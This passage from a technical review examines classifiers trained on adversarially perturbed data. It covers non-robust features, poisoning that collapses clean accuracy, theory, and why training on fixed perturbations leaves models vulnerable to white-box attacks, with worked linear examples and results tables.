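With fixed targets, each label goes with one set of wrong features, which makes the wrong rule easy to learn. Perturbing images towards the source model's least likely class could carry some of the same risk if that class is the same for most images with a given label.

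### Real features with the wrong label

The new classifier might have learned some arbitrary code that the attack leaves in the image, as in label leaking, instead of real features of other classes. Clean images don't contain such a code, so a classifier that relies on it should make roughly haphazard errors on them. But the classifiers trained on class-targeted CIFAR-10 images confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had linked, as expected if they had learned real features. If the attack had pushed dogs towards "cat", the new classifier labelled clean cats "dog". These consistent errors also explain how accuracy can fall below chance. The linear layer that Rando and colleagues trained only on PGD images may have failed on clean ones for the same reason.

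A second test kept the perturbed images and changed only their labels. Fowl and colleagues replaced each correct label with the source model's wrong prediction, so the perturbed dog was now labeled "cat". Accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the labels were the source model's full class probabilities, and to 78.98% when they were only its most probable class.

The source model's predictions could have passed on some of its knowledge even if the images contained nothing useful. To check this, Fowl and colleagues used the source model to label photographs of house numbers from another dataset and trained a ResNet-18 on them. It reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the labels carry some information, but they account for less than half of the accuracy reached with the perturbed images.

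Another experiment used the relabelled, class-targeted data without any pictures of cats. The new network could still recognise clean cats, which it had learned about only from perturbed pictures of another class. It failed on frogs because the cat pictures had been perturbed towards "frog" and were the only images with that label. It often classified frogs as trucks, since perturbed frog pictures were labelled "truck" and the network had evidently learned from their visible content as well as from the perturbation.

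### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues introduced the relabelling test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) to explain why adversarial examples exist. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person could notice it. If some of these patterns are faint, a small perturbation can reverse them.

Their definitions are for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that computes a number from the input, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

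$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Here, a non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified images, but not after an adversary has slightly perturbed them. The shape of an animal's ears is probably robust, while a faint texture in its fur may not be.

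To find out whether such features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image towards a target class, using 100 steps of PGD on a clean ResNet-50, and labelled the image with the target. On CIFAR-10 they capped the overall (Euclidean) size of the perturbation at 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, this changes each colour value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. New networks trained on the relabelled images had the following accuracy on clean test images:

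| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class, labelled as the target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class, labelled as the target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible content of an image is nearly useless for predicting its label. With the next class as the target, the visible content predicts the label perfectly, but a classifier relying only on it would get almost every clean image wrong, because every picture of a dog is labelled "frog" in training. The network still reached 43.7% on clean images, so it had learned a good deal from the perturbations, even with an easier rule available.

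When fixed perturbations are used with correct labels, the roles swap, so the visible content gives the right rule and the non-robust features give the wrong one. Both still fit the training data. In the experiments by Fowl and colleagues, the classifier relied almost entirely on the non-robust features. One reason may be that their limit of 8/255 per colour value allows perturbations with an overall size of up to 1.74, more than three times the cap used by Ilyas and colleagues.

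The same account explains why perturbations transfer between models. Two models trained on the same kind of data probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses these features would fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on relabelled images from the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations after ordinary training. A new classifier can therefore probably learn from a perturbation that transfers well, which may help or harm it.

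The source model determines which features the data contains. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered a random training image until the source model's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to a second image, then gave the altered image the second image's label. This should leave only the features that the source model uses. New networks trained normally on these images had similar clean accuracy, 87.7% with a normally trained source and 85.4% with an adversarially trained one. Under white-box attack with an overall budget of 0.5, their accuracy was 0.0% and 21.9%, respectively.

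Adversarial perturbations show a similar difference. Fowl and colleagues computed perturbations on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and a new ResNet-18 trained only on the perturbed images still reached 81.79% accuracy on clean images. Perturbations computed on a model that makes little use of non-robust features probably add few of them to the images.

### How far the explanation goes

Not every adversarial example uses features of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool a classifier by exploiting flaws specific to that model rather than features of the data. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, these perturbations do not transfer to other models, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful about clean images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the relabelling result but distinguishes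 such "adversarial bugs" from examples that use non-robust features.

Nakkiran's examples refute the claim that all adversarial examples come from features of the data, but Ilyas and colleagues say they never made that claim. Nakkiran's examples are less of a problem for explaining the results of the poisoning experiments, because ordinary PGD perturbations do transfer between clean models and networks learn from them.

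Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different objection: the attack might add faint traces of the target class's robust features, and the new network might learn from these instead. Goh found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the experiment with random targets. Leakage seems less likely to explain the result when the target is the next class, because the faint traces would have to compete with visible content that already predicts every label.

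Papers also disagree about how general these features are. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical data, but *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features are useful only for models trained with labels and do not carry over to other kinds of training. *Natural Jammers* also describes unaltered test images on which adversarially trained models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary models. Features that help on average can evidently cause harm on particular images, even unperturbed ones.

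*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This places the weakness in how the network stores patterns, whereas the other account places it in the patterns that the data contains. But networks with different architectures and starting weights learned from the same perturbed images, so at least part of what the perturbations contain can't be peculiar to one network.

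### Theory of learning from perturbations

The relabelling test raises the question of how a perturbation computed for one image can contain information about a whole class. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gave the first proof for a simple case. The proof covers two classes and a network with one hidden layer, trained for a very long time on nearly orthogonal images, meaning that no image overlaps much with any other.

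In this case the source model's answer depends only on a weighted sum of its training images $x_k$, each multiplied by its label $y_k$:

$$v = \sum_k \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ are positive, and the source model classifies an input $z$ by the sign of the inner product $\langle v, z\rangle$. The strongest perturbation towards a target label $t_n$ with overall size $\varepsilon$ is then

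$$\delta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This looks like noise, but it is a blend of all the training images, added for one class and subtracted for the other.

Now train a new network on the perturbed images with the target labels. If the perturbed images are nearly orthogonal too, its answer is the sign of a weighted average of $t_n \langle x_n + \delta_n, z\rangle$ over all of them. Since $t_n^2 = 1$, the perturbations contribute the same amount for every image, and the average becomes

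$$\underbrace{\text{average of } t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}_{\text{from the visible images}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\frac{\langle v, z\rangle}{\|v\|}}_{\text{from the perturbations}}$$

With random targets, the terms from the visible images largely cancel out, while those from the perturbations add up. The new classifier therefore gives the same answer as the source model for most inputs, even though its training labels looked random. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. If each image instead keeps its correct label and its perturbation points away from that label, the perturbation terms change sign and push the new classifier towards wrong answers.

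The experiments by Kumano and colleagues go beyond their theorem. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on relabelled images reached 77.1% accuracy when the perturbation's overall size was capped, and 54.9% when the attack could change only a few pixels. The researchers also trained networks on perturbed random noise instead of images. These networks reached 28% to 33% on MNIST digits but only about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. Perturbations alone therefore seem not to be enough for colour photographs.

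The proof relies on orthogonality, but real images are far from orthogonal. It also needs a perturbation budget that shrinks as the training set grows, which doesn't match practice. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes both restrictions. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder, and images similar to the one under attack receive more weight. The remainder matters less when the inputs have more features or the source model trains for longer. The new network agrees with the source model on inputs far enough from both models' class boundaries, provided the boundaries roughly match.

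In exchange, this version of the theory requires very wide networks, whose weights hardly change during training. It also covers only two-layer networks, so its "features" are the raw training images. Deep networks learn more abstract patterns, and neither proof shows how perturbations transmit those.

*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can separate single-step perturbations by label when they come from a two-layer network close to its random starting weights. This could help explain why new networks fit perturbed images so easily. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) derives the best linear classifier for perturbed data and shows that the perturbation adds a bias to it. This bias can change the classifier's accuracy on different subgroups of the clean data by different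 amounts.

### Adding clean images

The collapse needs a training set with almost no clean images. Fowl and colleagues left part of the data unperturbed and compared the result with training on that clean part alone. These are accuracies on clean test images, with perturbations at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with perturbed images | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with perturbed images |
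|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Including 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images in the training data raised accuracy from 6% to 85%. But training on those clean images alone gave an accuracy only three percentage points lower, and when half of the data was clean, adding the perturbed images slightly lowered accuracy. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports a similar result for perturbations computed on linear classifiers to make data unlearnable. A network trained only on the clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the perturbed 60% made almost no difference.

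A likely reason is that the wrong rule would misclassify the clean training images. Cat patterns now appear both in clean cats labelled "cat" and in perturbed dogs labelled "dog", so they no longer determine the label. The network could rely more on visible shapes, which would make it more robust. It could also learn to tell clean images from perturbed ones and keep a separate rule for each. Clean accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, so the table gives no evidence that the mixed networks resist any attack.

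In these mixtures each image appears once, either clean or perturbed. Someone training for robustness can instead keep all the clean images and add the perturbed copies. Bender and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell only slightly.

The clean images have to cover every class. In a face recognition experiment, Fowl and colleagues perturbed the training photos of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others unaltered. Accuracy on clean photos of the 50 people fell from 86% to 8%. The clean photos of other people evidently did not correct what the network learned about these 50.

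### Current-model training on the same data

Standard adversarial training can undo most of the damage without any clean images. A ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations computed against the model as it trained, reached 83.01% accuracy on clean test images. The other remedies Fowl and colleagues tried did far worse. Adding random noise during training gave 6.55%, blurring gave 11.94%, and blending pairs of images and their labels gave 15.86%.

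Geometry explains most of the difference. Each stored image $x + \delta$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$, so the original also lies within $\varepsilon$ of the stored image. Current-model training looks for the worst point within the budget around the stored image, and the original is one of the points it has to consider:

$$L(\theta, x, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta + \delta', y)$$

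If the right side is small, the classifier must also classify the clean training image correctly. A rule such as "cat patterns mean dog" fails this test because the current-model attack can remove the cat patterns again.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, which explains most of the remaining gap between 83.01% and the 94.56% of ordinary training. In a similar set-up, Tao and colleagues measured 82.17% for a ResNet-18 trained with current-model perturbations on clean CIFAR-10 images.

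Tao and colleagues then asked whether a different kind of fixed perturbation could survive current-model training and spoil the robustness it is meant to provide. They analysed a model with two classes, one strong feature with average value $y$, and many weak features with average value $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can shift each average by $\varepsilon$ in either direction, so current-model training leaves a feature useful only if its average is larger than $\varepsilon$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the averages for the class $y = +1$ are as follows:

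| Training data | Strong feature | Each weak feature | Strong, after current-model attack | Weak, after current-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed to raise the loss | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | No usable signal |
| Perturbed to lower the loss | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Perturbations that raise the source model's loss, like those of Fowl and colleagues, reverse the weak features, but current-model training removes these features anyway. The classifier then relies on the strong feature alone, just as it would after adversarial training on clean data. Perturbations that lower the loss strengthen the weak features so much that the current-model attack only returns them to their original level. The resulting classifier is the same as one trained normally on clean data, so it is not robust.

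In the model, the weak features of a normally trained classifier can resist perturbations smaller than $\eta$. This suggested to Tao and colleagues that a slightly robust network would be a better source than a clean one for their purpose. They tried several training budgets for the source and found that 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, did the most damage. Each new ResNet-18 in the next table trained on CIFAR-10 with current-model PGD at 8/255, except in the last row. AutoAttack is the combination of four strong attacks mentioned above:

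| Training images | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| Loss raised on a clean source | 77.35% | 49.95% | 46.13% |
| Loss lowered on a slightly robust source | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |
| The same, trained with a budget of 14/255 | 80.00% | 52.92% | 48.63% |

The perturbations from a clean source lowered clean accuracy by about five points and left robustness nearly intact. Those that lowered the loss reduced accuracy under PGD by 13 points but raised clean accuracy, so they would seem helpful to someone who checked only clean accuracy. A larger training budget repaired the damage. Tao and colleagues prove that a training budget twice the perturbation budget is always enough if training succeeds, because every point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the stored image.

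A slightly robust source can also make the usual, loss-raising perturbations more harmful to current-model training. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, they lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 57.15% to 46.71%, while loss-lowering perturbations lowered it to 38.17%. On CIFAR-100, the loss-raising perturbations lowered accuracy by only about two points.

Perturbed images can still be valuable when clean ones are scarce. When only 10% of CIFAR-10 was left clean, current-model training on that 10% alone gave 30.65% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adding the other 90%, perturbed to raise the loss, increased this to 48.33%, close to the result for the full clean dataset. In ordinary training, adding the same proportion of perturbed images raised clean accuracy by only three points.

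## Why the new classifier fails against attacks computed on itself

The stored perturbations were computed from the source model's weights, whereas a white-box attacker computes perturbations from the new classifier's weights. Training on the stored perturbations changes which patterns the new classifier relies on, so the attack that harms it most can be very different from the ones it saw in training. For a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the exact difference, and the new classifier can be easier to attack than the source model.

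### How training reverses a weight

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who chooses perturbations, and a defender, who chooses weights. Each player makes the best response to the other's last move. If the defender starts with a normally trained model, the first round is the same as training on fixed perturbations with no clean data.

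Their inputs belong to one of two classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. Feature $i$ has an average of $y\mu_i$ in class $y$, and the features are independent of each other within each class. The classifier's answer is the sign of the score $w \cdot x$. The worst perturbation for given weights is

$$\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$$

The perturbation is the same for every input in a class, so it shifts the whole class towards the boundary. Balcan and colleagues count a feature as non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, so the shift can cancel or reverse the feature's average. For a single feature, this agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

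Suppose a non-robust feature has a positive weight in the source model. In the perturbed data, its average for class $+1$ is $\mu_i - \varepsilon$, which is zero or negative. The feature now points to the wrong class, or to neither, and the best linear classifier for these data gives it a negative weight or none. Balcan and colleagues prove this for a standard loss, that of a support vector machine with a penalty on large weights:

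$$w_i^{\text{source}} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_i^{\text{new}} \le 0, \qquad\qquad w_i^{\text{source}} < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_i^{\text{new}} \ge 0$$

An attack computed on the new classifier follows the sign of the new weight, so it pushes the feature in the opposite direction from the stored perturbation. For example, if a feature has an average of 0.2 and the budget is 0.3, the stored perturbation lowers the average to −0.1, and the new classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The new attack then raises the average to 0.5. The two perturbed values differ by 0.6, the most the budget allows.

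Writing out the score shows why current-model perturbations don't reward this reversal. Let $\phi$ be the source model's weights and $w$ the new classifier's. The classifier is right when $y$ times its score is positive, and the two kinds of perturbation change this product as follows:

$$\text{current-model:}\quad y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{fixed:}\quad y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,\text{sign}(\phi_i)$$

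An attack computed on the current model lowers the correct class's score by $\varepsilon |w_i|$ for each feature, whatever the sign of the weight. A fixed perturbation lowers it by that amount only where $w_i$ and $\phi_i$ have the same sign, and raises it where the signs differ. This is a clear case of label leaking, because the perturbation is the label multiplied by a constant vector.

### A worked example with 101 features

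Suppose one strong feature has an average of $1$ for "yes" inputs and $-1$ for "no" inputs, and 100 weak features have averages of $0.2$ and $-0.2$. Each feature is normally distributed around its average with variance 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, only the strong feature is robust.

Fisher's linear classifier is convenient here because it has an explicit formula. Its weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1} m$, where $m$ lists the averages of the "yes" inputs in the training data and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much the features vary and how far they vary together. With a large enough training set, its accuracy on clean inputs and under a fresh attack is

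$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|}{\|w\|}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ lists the averages of the clean "yes" inputs, $\|w\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The clean model has a weight of 1 on the strong feature and 0.2 on each weak one. Its average score for a "yes" input is $1 + 100 \times 0.2^2 = 5$, and $\|w\| = \sqrt{1 + 4} = 2.24$. Accuracy is therefore $\Phi(2.24)$, or 98.7%. An attack lowers the score by $0.3 \times (1 + 20) = 6.3$, to $-1.3$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-0.58)$, or 28%. The weak features contribute 4 of the 5 points in the average score and 6 of the 6.3 points lost to the attack.

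Now store these perturbations and train on them alone. The averages of the "yes" inputs are 0.7 for the strong feature and $-0.1$ for each weak one. The perturbation is constant within a class, so the variances stay at 1, and the new weights are simply $0.7$ and $-0.1$. Their length is $\|w\| = \sqrt{0.49 + 1} = 1.22$. For the "yes" inputs, the average scores are:

- on the stored perturbations, $0.7 \times 0.7 + 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.49$, which gives 89% accuracy;
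- on clean inputs, $0.7 - 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = -1.3$, which gives 14%;
- under a fresh attack, $-1.3 - 0.3 \times (0.7 + 10) = -4.51$, which gives 0.01%.

Someone who tested this classifier only with the source model's perturbations would think it a clear success. The next table adds classifiers that also trained on clean data, and one that uses nothing but the strong feature:

| Training data | Clean inputs | Stored perturbations | Fresh attack |
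|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 98.7% | 28% | 28% |
| Perturbed only | 14% | 89% | 0.01% |
| Ten perturbed copies to one clean | 44% | 87% | 2.5% |
| Two perturbed copies to one clean | 81% | 78% | 64% |
| Half perturbed, half clean | 89% | 72% | 72% |
| Strong feature alone | 84% | 76% | 76% |

Under a fresh attack, no linear classifier can do better than the 76% in the last row, because any weight on a weak feature then hurts more than it helps.

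### Why clean data helps in this example

With half the data clean, the weak features average $0.05$, halfway between $0.2$ and $-0.1$. That alone would give them some positive weight. But the perturbation also moves all the features together, and Fisher's classifier accounts for this. On "yes" inputs, the weak features add up to 20 on average in the clean copy and to $-10$ in the perturbed one. A classifier that relied on this sum would give very different scores to inputs of the same class.

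If $q$ is the share of perturbed data, this common movement adds $c = q(1-q)\varepsilon^2$ to every entry of the covariance matrix. The formula for the weights then reduces to subtracting the same number from each average:

$$w_i = m_i - \frac{c\,\sum_j m_j}{1 + 101\,c}$$

For $q = 0.5$, $c$ is $0.0225$ and the averages add up to $0.85 + 5 = 5.85$, so the formula subtracts $0.040$. The strong feature keeps a weight of $0.81$, but each weak one has only $0.0098$. All the weights are still positive, so the perturbation that harms the new classifier most is the stored one it trained on. Its accuracy is therefore 72% under both the stored attack and a fresh one.

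With ten perturbed copies for each clean example, the average of each weak feature is $-0.073$. The correction raises its weight only to $-0.045$, so the reversal remains, and accuracy under a fresh attack is 2.5%. The weak weights are zero when about 61% of the data is perturbed, and the classifier then matches the last row of the table. This share is easy to miss, because at 67% perturbed, or two copies to one, accuracy under a fresh attack has already fallen from 76% to 64%. A trainer who doesn't know the features' averages would have to try several shares and test each with a white-box attack.

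Balcan and colleagues also show that suitable fixed perturbations exist even with no clean data. Their game has an equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither player can improve on. At this equilibrium, the attacker shifts each robust feature by the full budget but each non-robust feature only by its average, which brings that average to zero. A classifier trained on those data gives the non-robust features no weight, and every equilibrium leads to the same classifier. In the example, the attacker would shift the weak features by 0.2 instead of 0.3.

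A clean source model doesn't produce these perturbations because its worst perturbation uses the full budget on every feature that has any weight. Reducing the budget to 0.2 would solve the problem here, but only because all the weak features have the same average. If their averages differed, it would reverse a feature with an average of 0.05 to −0.15, while one with an average of 0.28 would keep a useful 0.08 and remain open to an attack of size 0.3.

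### More directions in a deep network

Fisher's classifier has to use one set of weights for clean and perturbed inputs alike, and that is why clean data helps it. A deep network can use a separate rule for each. Suppose the example had 2,500 weak features, and look only at their sum, which varies around each of these averages with a standard deviation of 50:

| Input | Average sum of the weak features | A rule that fits the training data |
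|---|---|---|
| Clean "yes" | 500 | "Yes" above 375 |
| Perturbed "no" | 250 | "No" from 0 to 375 |
| Perturbed "yes" | −250 | "Yes" from −375 to 0 |
| Clean "no" | −500 | "No" below −375 |

This rule classifies more than 99% of both the clean and the perturbed inputs correctly. But an attacker can lower each weak feature of a clean "yes" input by 0.1, which reduces the sum to about 250 and changes the output to "no". This change uses a third of the budget and goes in the same direction as the stored perturbation. The classifier gets the input right after the full step because it was trained on that step, but gets it wrong when the input is moved only partway.

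Most attacks on a deep network also have other directions to choose from. The stored dataset usually contains only one perturbed point for each image out of all those within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many separate directions can fool a network by looking for perturbations that are perpendicular to one another. If $g$ is the gradient, the strongest perturbation raises a linear loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. They show how to construct $k$ perpendicular perturbations $r_1, \dots, r_k$, each using the full budget on every feature, such that on average

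$$g \cdot r_j \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With 49 directions, each still has about a seventh of the maximum effect. So if the strongest perturbation has seven times the effect needed to change the classifier's answer, dozens of unrelated directions can also change it. On a normally trained Inception v3, Tramèr and colleagues found more than 50 such directions for 30% of the 500 correctly classified images they tested. They stopped looking after 100 directions per image.

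When the network had trained with perturbations from two frozen sources as well as its own, the same search found large sets of directions around only a small fraction of images. The network did change, but the search covers only single steps that follow the gradient at the original image. An attacker who recomputes the gradient after every step isn't limited to these directions, and such attacks still succeeded.

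### Why current-model training avoids the reversal

In the theorem by Balcan and colleagues, the defender trains to the optimum against perturbations of the latest model before the attacker moves again. If this game continues for many rounds, the weights of non-robust features can keep changing sign. The theorem does not show that standard adversarial training fails, because in practice the trainer recomputes the perturbations after every small change to the weights.

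Balcan and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s at $\varepsilon = 64/255$. They compared ordinary alternation between attack and training with a direct method, in which they expressed the worst perturbation as a formula in the weights and minimised the resulting loss. With one weight update per attack, the two methods reached similar robust accuracy. With two updates per attack, the alternating method's robust accuracy was about 10 points lower, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. The direct method improved slightly with more updates.

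The formulas above explain the agreement at one update, which the paper calls surprising. The direct method penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and the slope of that penalty is $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. An attack computed on the current weights adds exactly the same term to the gradient, as long as the trainer uses it for only one update. After that, some weights may have changed sign, so the perturbation no longer matches their signs. Training on fixed perturbations is the extreme case, because it uses one attack for many thousands of updates.

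A synthetic test shows how misleading clean accuracy can be. The data had one robust feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones that together predicted it almost perfectly. The alternating method produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under attack. The direct method reached 70% on both, the accuracy of the robust feature alone.

### Income predictions from census records

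The most direct comparison on real data comes from the census experiment of Rivas and Frank, with its ten perturbed copies to one clean. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, and a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The attack changes only the numerical fields, and $\varepsilon$ is in standard deviations of each field. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and on everyone else, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. These are the results under ten-step PGD computed on each finished model:

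| Model and training | No attack | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | $\varepsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no defence | 76.45% | 73.08% | 68.82% | 64.12% |
| with fixed perturbations | 69.56% | 54.98% | 40.38% | 29.58% |
| with current-model perturbations | 74.02% | 73.28% | 72.54% | 71.88% |
| Small network, no defence | 78.27% | 73.77% | 68.58% | 62.75% |
| with fixed perturbations | 78.61% | 34.12% | 13.17% | 4.45% |
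| with current-model perturbations | 77.53% | 76.61% | 75.55% | 74.20% |

Training on fixed perturbations made both models much easier to attack than training with no defence. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the attack reversed 93.6% of the correct predictions of the small network trained this way, compared with 18.6% for the undefended network and 3.3% for the one trained on current-model perturbations. The small network trained on fixed perturbations also had the highest clean accuracy in the table, so a test without an attack would not reveal the problem.

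The attack also reversed the ranking of people by predicted income. Rivas and Frank measured the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. Guessing gives 0.5. For the small network trained on fixed perturbations, the AUC was 0.91 on clean records and 0.02 under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The attacked model therefore still separated the two groups very well, but in the wrong order, much like the linear classifier with reversed weights.

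The damage at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ suggests that label leaking is involved. Most people in these census records have no capital gains or losses, so those two fields have the same value in most records. If a perturbation moves such a field slightly up for one label and slightly down for the other, the direction of the shift identifies the label almost perfectly. The new model would then learn to use that direction, and a white-box attacker could fool it by shifting the field the opposite way. This would also explain why the small network does well on clean records, where there is no shift and it has to use the other fields. Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation.

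The ratio of ten perturbed copies to one clean record is also unfavourable, as the worked example shows. The study's training attack always starts from the unaltered record and involves no randomness, so the ten copies would be identical and would only give the perturbed data ten times the weight. An equal mix of clean and perturbed records might have worked better.

Rivas and Frank used a single dataset and two small models. For the fixed perturbations they report only averages, because they didn't keep the values from individual runs. The other results in the table come from three runs each and varied by less than one percentage point between runs, so chance is unlikely to account for gaps of 40 to 70 points. Their training attack was also weak, since its ten steps of 0.01 could change a field by at most 0.10. Even so, training with perturbations computed on the current model was enough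 to protect the models at 0.3.

### The same pattern in other classifiers

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) describes a similar collapse in Fuzzy ARTMAP, a classifier that learns in a single pass through the data and adds categories as it goes, whereas a neural network adjusts its weights over many epochs. Training on perturbations from a fixed, normally trained model made the classifier add many categories, but its accuracy still collapsed under white-box attack on all four image datasets.

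Under transferred attacks, the same training gave the best results of all the methods on two datasets. The paper's AURAC score, which combines accuracy at different attack strengths, rose from 48.4% to 63.8% on the handwritten digits of USPS and from 79.8% to 82.1% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On MNIST and a set of handwritten letters, where the undefended classifier already scored above 92%, adversarial training lowered the score.

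According to the paper, the stored perturbations become outdated because they were aimed at the old boundary between the classes, and training moves that boundary. In the linear example, training moves the boundary away from the stored points, which can leave the new classifier vulnerable on the opposite side.

The ImageNet networks of Tramèr and colleagues are a less direct test, because they were also trained on single-step perturbations computed on the networks themselves. Adding perturbations from frozen models did not make them robust to white-box attacks that take several steps or begin with a random one. Tramèr and colleagues mention a conjecture that only larger networks can resist such attacks.

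*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compares ensemble adversarial training with a method in which a second network learns to generate perturbations while the classifier trains, so the perturbations keep adapting to the classifier. The adaptive method did better under white-box attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Under transferred attacks, it also did better on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN the better method depended on the attack. Adapting the perturbations to the classifier therefore seems to matter most when the attacker has the classifier's weights.

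Two other studies retrained the attacked model instead of training a new one. In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) worked with images of breast tissue with and without cancer. They computed adversarial examples on a trained network with FGSM, PGD and a similar iterated attack, added them to the training data and retrained only the network's last few layers. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.3%, and the retrained network resisted 90% of the known adversarial examples.

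The new classifier did not resist attacks computed on itself as well as it resisted those from the separate model. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues found that they could generate new attacks "without much difficulty", but they give no success rate, so their result supports the general pattern without showing how large the effect is. They call this kind of adversarial training a never-ending defence, because attackers can respond to each round of retraining with new attacks. Retraining left the early layers unchanged, which may have made the network easier to attack again than a new one would be.

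*Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded against networks retrained on adversarial images. Both attacks used the gradients of the retrained network, and Carlini-Wagner uses optimisation to find a small perturbation that changes the answer. FGSM succeeded less often than before, which may be a sign of gradient masking, and black-box attacks failed. The paper concludes that retraining makes networks easy to defend, since access to the gradients is a strong assumption, but that conclusion holds only against attackers who can't get the weights.

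PubDef, the MNIST network of Bender and colleagues, and the ResNet-18 trained only on PGD images also had accuracy at or near zero under white-box PGD. PubDef and the MNIST network were trained on clean data as well, so a large share of clean data evidently doesn't protect a neural network the way it protects Fisher's classifier.

### Results that seem to point the other way

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, report a clear improvement after what they call static adversarial training. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image once, to mislead a normally trained ResNet-18, and trained another network with these images. They then generated new test images against each finished network. The score is accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on clean ones:

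| Test images altered to mislead | Ordinary network | Network trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 57.82 | 89.13 |
| The network trained on altered images | 58.03 | 78.61 |

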